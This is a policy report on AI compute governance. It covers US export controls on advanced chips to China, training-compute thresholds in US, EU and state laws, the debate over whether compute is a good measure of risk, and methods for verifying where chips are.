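In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it should refuse export applications for the H200 and similar chips and began judging each one on its merits. Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* gives the new ceiling as a score of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to US customers,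 buyers had to follow screening procedures, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips therefore passed through US territory, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in January that selling the H200 under these conditions would strengthen US technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports another reason officials discussed. If Chinese developers could buy good American chips, they might put less money and effort into Chinese ones, while the United States kept its newest designs for itself.

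The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the companies held off on buying after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials reportedly feared that someone could tamper with the chips on their way through the United States. They also wanted to support Chinese chipmakers.

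The gap between approvals and deliveries makes official statements about this trade hard to interpret. Kessler testified in July 2026 that such exports were "minimal". Records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee later released show that Kessler's department had approved 879,868 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), which reports the records, notes that an approved chip did not necessarily reach China. Kessler's description fits deliveries up to that time, since Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, but it does not fit the department's approvals or Nvidia's later sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips.

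On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Around 600,000 H200s were then stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

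CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has since suggested letting Chinese customers buy Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer designs have overtaken them.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A company can use a chip without importing it. A Chinese developer, for example, can rent H100s in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model. This was legal for years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy chips.

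The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a new rule in November 2026. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale takes the unusual wording as a sign that government departments had disagreed.

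The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other places, most of them under US arms embargoes. "Significant" means a total score above 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on 750 H100s, so the limit blocks the largest projects but still allows smaller ones.

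Linked data centres that share work count as one, which prevents a provider from dividing a large training run among neighbouring buildings. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for inference, because each site could run its own copy.

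National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre's owner needs a licence to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit. Data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days to obtain one. Suppliers must find out who ultimately owns each customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

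BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of re-export to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt but must report their shipments. These requirements partly restore the Diffusion Rule's approach of regulating third countries, although the document that introduced them also repealed that rule.

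The new rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS had earlier asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over rented computing. That request suggests BIS doubted it already had that power. A data centre's owner could argue that BIS can regulate a chip's export but not a service that a foreign company later provides with it.

Beijing promised unspecified countermeasures, Stanciuc reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) also reports Nvidia's reply that demand from other customers exceeded supply, so total revenue would not suffer.

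Several bills would take some of these decisions away from the administration. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes four. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to track where their chips are, and the Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of legal authority over rented computing. In July 2026 lawmakers moved three of the measures on China into the annual defence bill, which is difficult for a president to veto. Chow, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), called this a new escalation.

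The bills gained support in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his post after media reports linked him to a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him. On 3 December, an advocate of the bills gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

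### Smuggling, Chinese production and each country's compute

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a country with looser rules and then send them to China. Nobody knows how many chips arrive this way, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest figure would be enough for a substantial cluster, and the middle one would supply nearly five of the 29,000-chip clusters described earlier. But smuggled chips cost more, come without support from the manufacturer and may arrive in batches too small for a large training run. The controls evidently made compute more expensive in China without cutting off the supply.

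Chinese production has grown since 2022, but from a low base. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC had no EUV machines and used older lithography equipment in several passes, which is slower and produces more defective chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip, has about four fifths of the H100's nominal arithmetic speed.

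Quantity has been the harder problem. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private estimates were considerably higher. His department later approved 879,868 foreign chips in about half a year, more than four times his figure for Huawei's annual output. Production has probably risen since, but it also depends on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have struggled to make in large amounts.

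In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a component made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which US rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. Another company had ordered it. BIS responded with a rule requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS trusts the designer or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

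Estimates of each country's total compute are uncertain too. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the combined performance of known AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The data covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines. The difference is so large that hidden clusters probably do not reverse it. It is harder to say how much of the difference the controls caused, because US companies were also spending far more on data centres than Chinese ones.

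### The dispute over costs and benefits

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced chips help China's armed forces and intelligence services, and that the United States has no reason to sell them to a rival. "We are arming China by selling these chips," Representative Michael McCaul said in November 2026. Even controls that let some chips through can serve the supporters' aims. If Chinese developers pay more for compute and get less of it, they train fewer large models and run them for fewer users. The scaling laws imply, however, that even a tenfold shortage of compute raises a model's loss only modestly, so the controls have to create a large difference in compute before capability clearly differs.

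Critics reply that the controls cost US companies sales and push China to replace their products. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* argues that the restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment and reduced the revenue that US firms can spend on research. It also objects to fixed technical limits because they go out of date quickly and need repeated correction. The MTOPS limits had the same weakness. Asia Society discusses a sliding scale that would keep US firms in the Chinese market by letting them sell older chips as newer ones appear.

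Losing sales in China has so far done little visible harm to Nvidia. In early 2026 the company reported that its revenue had grown 73 percent in a year, even though it expected no data-centre sales in China. It was selling every advanced chip it could get, so chips that did not go to China went to other buyers. The loss would matter more if demand elsewhere fell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion in the coming years, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* (2026).

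The argument about substitution has better evidence, though not all of it favours looser rules. China has supported its chipmakers generously since 2022, and Chinese companies that cannot rely on foreign suppliers have a strong reason to buy from domestic ones. But when the United States relaxed its controls by offering the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own industry. This suggests that selling chips to China no longer does much to discourage substitution. Sales might have done more in 2022, before Chinese leaders had seen Washington cut off the supply and then reverse its decisions several times.

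China was also pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, as its Loongson processor project shows. Controls on chipmaking equipment may therefore matter more than controls on chips. A shipment of H200s gives Chinese developers a fixed amount of compute, while an advanced lithography machine could help a Chinese fab produce chips for years.

### Rivalry and scaling as causes

The officials who wrote the 2022 rules gave wider reasons for them than the growth of training compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) named weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses as the dangers of advanced chips and supercomputers. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the bureau's concern that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities", meaning machines that reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.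 BIS mentioned AI as one of the uses of such machines, but did not mention AGI or the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system.

Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had explained the strategy in a speech in September 2022. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but Sullivan said that this was no longer enough and that in advanced chips the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible". His argument was about rivalry and would apply to any technology of similar military and economic importance. The rules appeared nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought language models to wide public attention.

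The rule's technical details show more of scaling's influence. The rule defined a supercomputer by its speed on 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, which suits weapons simulation. For chips, it used a score that gives full credit for calculations on the shorter numbers used in AI, and a limit on the links that join chips into training clusters. The main products it stopped were the A100 and H100, which Nvidia sold largely for AI. Rivalry with China explains why the United States wanted to restrict an important technology, and it had already led to computer controls in the 1990s, when AI played no part. Scaling helps explain why officials chose these chips, and why the restriction affected AI developers much more than the MTOPS limits had.

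AI later became more prominent in the official reasons for the controls. The rules of December 2024 aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI, and the announcement of November 2026 called the restricted products "super intelligence" chips. The policy still shifted with trade negotiations, as when Trump reopened H200 sales after a meeting with Xi. All of these rules govern who may obtain or use chips, so a US company with 100,000 H100s needs no export licence to train any model it chooses in the United States.

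## Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute

Export licences control who may obtain chips, but developers that already have enough chips can still face rules on how they use them. Some of these rules depend on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶, the figure used in a 2023 presidential order that is no longer in force. These laws require developers to report on their models, test them or publish safety plans. Unlike some proposed treaties, none of them forbids large training runs.

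Developers count their own training compute, because no authority measures it directly. Since a developer can estimate the total before training begins, a law can require notice months before anyone could test what the model does. Lawmakers also have to decide which computation counts. The main training run does, but a developer may use a great deal more computation for generating artificial training data, later rounds of training and failed experiments.

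### Executive Order 14110

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These were models with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters that could, for example, use deception to escape human control, or help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

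A company cannot be sure early in a project whether its model will have such abilities. Until the Commerce Department worked out its own technical test, the duty to report applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations on whole numbers counted as well as FLOP, so a developer could not avoid the rule by changing the number format. Companies could proceed without permission, but they had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the finished parameters, and how the model behaved when testers tried to make it do harm.

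For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general limit. About 29 H100s could perform that many in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, so a university laboratory could have come under the order. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took fewer operations to train and would have fallen below even this limit.

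Anyone who owned a very large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for machines in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed at their 16-bit rate, and at 40 percent utilisation they would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A developer with 29,000 H100s could do the same work in 100 days, so it would have had to report the model but not the cluster. A company could also stay below the cluster threshold by spreading its machines over several sites.

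The order told the Commerce Department to propose similar reporting by American cloud companies when foreign customers trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. This reporting covered only training that met both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations for the model and 10²⁰ operations per second for the cluster.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The threshold had lasted less than 15 months. Because it came from an executive order, Trump could remove it without a vote in Congress.

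### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, into two classes. All providers must keep technical documentation, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft.

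The legal test for the stricter class is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, keeps that figure after that month's amendments. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the stricter class, based on the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and other criteria listed in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's *Annex XIII*.

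A second, lower figure helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists two features that together indicate such a model: training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the small models behind the draft were academic or non-profit research projects, and so a poor guide to what the Act should cover. It then listed eight widely used models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training had taken from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A provider can still avoid the classification by showing that its model is narrow. For example,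 a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

The guidelines describe two familiar ways to estimate compute, 6ND and the hardware calculation that OpenAI used for AlexNet. Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their number format, so training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic does not lower the count.

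Providers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments that only informed the researchers, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. When a smaller model learns from a larger one, a method called distillation, the provider can also leave out the larger model's training. A company could therefore use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model for internal use and sell a distilled version that took 5 × 10²⁴. The presumption would not cover the distilled version, so the Commission would have to notice it and designate it.

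A provider must estimate a model's total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the number to two significant figures and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep checking for as long as the model is in use, because later training adds to the total.

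### Rebutting the presumption

With its notice, a provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider has the burden of proof and should supply test results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The European Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at that time, partly by how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce.

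The provider has to meet all the stricter duties while it waits for the Commission's answer. Before the Commission rejects its arguments, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative has to wait at least six months before asking for reconsideration, and needs new reasons.

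Because the procedure compares a model with the best models of the day, it is more flexible than a fixed threshold. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the largest in the world in 2023, but a company that used the same amount in late 2026 could plausibly argue that its model was well behind the leaders. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the number as an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

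The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

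### Llama 3.1 405B under both thresholds

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware method gives a similar answer. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours of training, which comes to about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Assuming that the chips ran at top speed would give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wrongly put the model over the American threshold.

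On either correct estimate, the model's training compute is about four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one, and an error of 30 percent would not move it across either. In the EU, Meta must therefore treat it as a model with systemic risk or persuade the Commission otherwise. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk. Llama would probably not have qualified anyway, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate terms, and the Commission says such restrictions disqualify a licence. In California, the same model is not a "frontier model", although Meta is one of the richest companies in the state.

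Regulators must also decide who is responsible for a downloaded model after someone changes it. In the EU, a company takes over the provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3,700 H100s running for 100 days. Removing a model's safety training can take far less compute. Researchers did it to Llama 2 Chat for $200. The European Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

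### Why California vetoed one bill and passed another

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the duties SB 1047 would have imposed. Before training, a developer would have needed safety plans, protection against theft and a way to shut the whole system down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and outside auditors would have checked its compliance. Companies that rented out computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers meant to train such a model. A first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer 10 percent of what it had spent on the model's computation, and later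 ones 30 percent.

The same committee describes the threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations "per second". A machine that fast would need about 100 billion H100s. The error had no legal effect, but it shows that people who scrutinise these laws can confuse FLOP, a total, with FLOP/s, a rate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's basic functions, whether or not anyone relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do.

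A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) calls it the first state law to set safety and transparency rules for the most advanced AI. The law does not address the small, specialised models that Newsom had worried about, but Wiener eased the burden on companies above the threshold. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement or ban on risky releases, and mostly requires developers to publish what they do.

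Every "frontier developer" must publish basic information about a new model when it releases it, such as its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. "Large" frontier developers, those whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

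### Why revenue joined compute

SB 1047 had tried to spare smaller developers with a test based on the cost of training. SB 53 bases its test on the company's revenue instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that having two tiers allows stricter duties for developers with more resources, while every developer above the compute threshold still has some duties. The law uses compute to identify models that might be dangerous and revenue to identify companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff. As chips get cheaper, smaller firms will be able to afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but the revenue test will exempt them from most of the duties.

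Politics also influenced the figure. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and Wiener raised it to $500 million as one of several concessions to opponents. Other concessions removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By comparison, the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

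Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the largest models in the world and remain in the lighter tier. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from using a subsidiary to qualify for that tier, but it does not address laboratories that have large investments and little revenue.

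SB 53 also gives the state less warning than the EU gets. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but the law does not require it to announce the run. *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, says that later fine-tuning and other major changes count towards the total. Someone who only fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model is not normally a frontier developer, because the definition requires them to have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model themselves.

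New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test based on computing cost instead of revenue. That version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them for more than $5 million, which would have closed the gap that the EU's counting rules leave. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

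Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which copies California's two tiers but adds yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York.

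| Law | Training compute | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | In effect since January 2026 |
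| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Audits from January 2028 |

The state laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, wherever the company is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) therefore calls them "essentially" a national framework. It also reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and designed a voluntary policy to match all three laws. The firm doubts that Congress will pass a federal law soon. In December 2025, however, the White House told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting standard that would override state rules. Courts might not accept that such a standard can override state rules without an act of Congress.

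### How many models are above each line

In July 2026, Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at "a handful", and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The first two figures are hard to reconcile if "by 2027" means the start of that year. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. That is the latest firm count, though the total must be higher now because models that cross the threshold stay above it. Outsiders can't count much more accurately while the leading developers keep their training compute secret. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list leaves out models that their developers don't offer in the EU.

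Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They expected the number of models added to grow each year. If they are right, the EU will go from supervising a few leading companies to a fair part of the industry, unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts many rebuttals.

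### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had not shown why danger should begin at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. She also argued that scaling laws can't be used to justify these thresholds, because they predict only average error.

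One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which an institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023. Much smaller models soon outperformed it, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024. By the formula 6ND, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the Llama model took about 7.2 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. Better data and training methods had more than made up the difference within seven months. After training, a model may also become much more capable if it can search documents, use software tools or work through a problem in steps, none of which adds to its training compute.

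A fixed threshold, like Hibbard's limit on learning machines, therefore comes to cover ordinary models while dangerous ones become possible below it. Hooker also warned that companies will adapt to a measure once it becomes a legal target. A developer near the limit can train with slightly less compute and use more to run the model, or distil a small model from a large one.

This is a serious objection to any law that treats compute as a measurement of danger, and Newsom used part of it to justify his veto. But the Falcon and Llama models compared were made at different times. Among models made in the same year with similar methods, those trained with far more compute still tend to be more capable. The comparison therefore supports revising compute thresholds often more than it supports abandoning them.

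In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators should not use it alone to choose safeguards. They want regulators to use it as a first filter. Models above the threshold would go on to tests and risk assessments, and the results would determine what the developer has to do. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check the estimate against the developer's chips and cloud bills. Direct tests of ability cost more, depend on the tester's skill and can't begin until there is a model to test. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until after release.

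If the threshold is only a filter, including a harmless model does limited harm, because its developer just has to do some paperwork and testing. The models it misses are a greater concern, since nobody is obliged to test them. The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 was one attempt to cover such models, and the Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ is another. The three state laws contain neither provision.

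Existing laws also differ in how closely they follow Heim and Koessler's recommendations for using compute. The EU's law comes closest because a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the stricter class, although the duties apply in the meantime. In California, a company above both thresholds must comply even if it can show that its model is harmless. This requirement is easier to defend for duties to publish information than it would have been for SB 1047's restrictions on release.

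### Proposals to revise or replace the thresholds

Hooker recommended that governments that keep compute thresholds adjust them as the technology changes and combine them with other measures. Kumar and Manning examined a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. The regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers now treat as a secret. A moving threshold also releases models from supervision once much larger ones appear, even if the older models can still help someone make a pathogen.

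The experts Newsom appointed after his veto took a position similar to Hooker's in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025). They advised lawmakers not to rely on a single measure and to make sure they could replace the measures as well as the thresholds. SB 53 follows this advice only in part. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year and can suggest criteria based on what a model can do, but the legislature has to pass a new law before any change takes effect. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the law's scope by regulation.

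In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change. They would regulate companies instead of models, selecting them by characteristics such as total spending on AI research and development. A company that divided its work among many smaller models, or moved computation from training to use, would remain covered. Such a rule would also cover a company's office security and internal use of AI, which a rule about a single product can miss. The large-developer tier in the state laws is a small step in this direction, but a company enters it only by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small group with an unusually efficient method would escape a test based on spending as well as one based on compute.

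A 2026 executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models without setting a compute threshold. Crowell & Moring report that the order left it to the director of the National Security Agency to define which models the scheme covers. The director can take account of new methods much faster than a legislature could, but developers cannot tell from their own plans whether the scheme will apply to them, as they could with a published compute threshold.

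The American state laws already use tests of ability, but only for developers that the compute threshold covers. A large developer's safety plan must describe the levels of ability at which the developer would consider a model capable of catastrophic harm, and what it would do if a model reached them. The developer chooses those levels, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for them.

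## Monitoring where AI chips are and what they do

Compute thresholds depend on developers to count their own operations, and export licences depend on buyers to keep chips where they promised. To check, an authority could try to find out who owns each chip, where it is and what it is computing. Sales records already contain a good deal of information about ownership. Engineers have shown that existing chips can help confirm their own location, and in late 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its tracking software. Checking what a chip computes is much harder, and the main proposals for doing so are still research projects.

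Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten methods that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. These are eight of them:

| Aim | Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Identity checks on buyers | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
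| Location | Checks of shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Location | On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Location | Video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Location | Random requests to return chips | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location | Signal delay | New | High | Not invasive |
| Use | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
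| Use | Audits of the capacity that cloud companies supply | New | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Two of the ten methods check how chips are used, using business records and the amount of computing capacity a customer rents. None of the ten examines the computation itself.

### Registers and inspections

A chip register would give every advanced AI chip an identity number and record its owners from the factory to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to accounting for nuclear material. Chips are hard to follow after they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to users and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. The rest go through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know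 it means to divert the chips, though they are not allowed to deliberately ignore warning signs.

BIS already has parts of a register, since licence applications and export filings list quantities and buyers. These records show how many chips a company has received over the years but not how many it has now. Foreign data centres that the bureau had approved in advance also had to keep inventories and report twice a year. The rule of November 2026 removed that scheme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

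A register would reveal how much computing power each company has and when it is expanding, which competitors would like to know, but nothing about the company's models or data.

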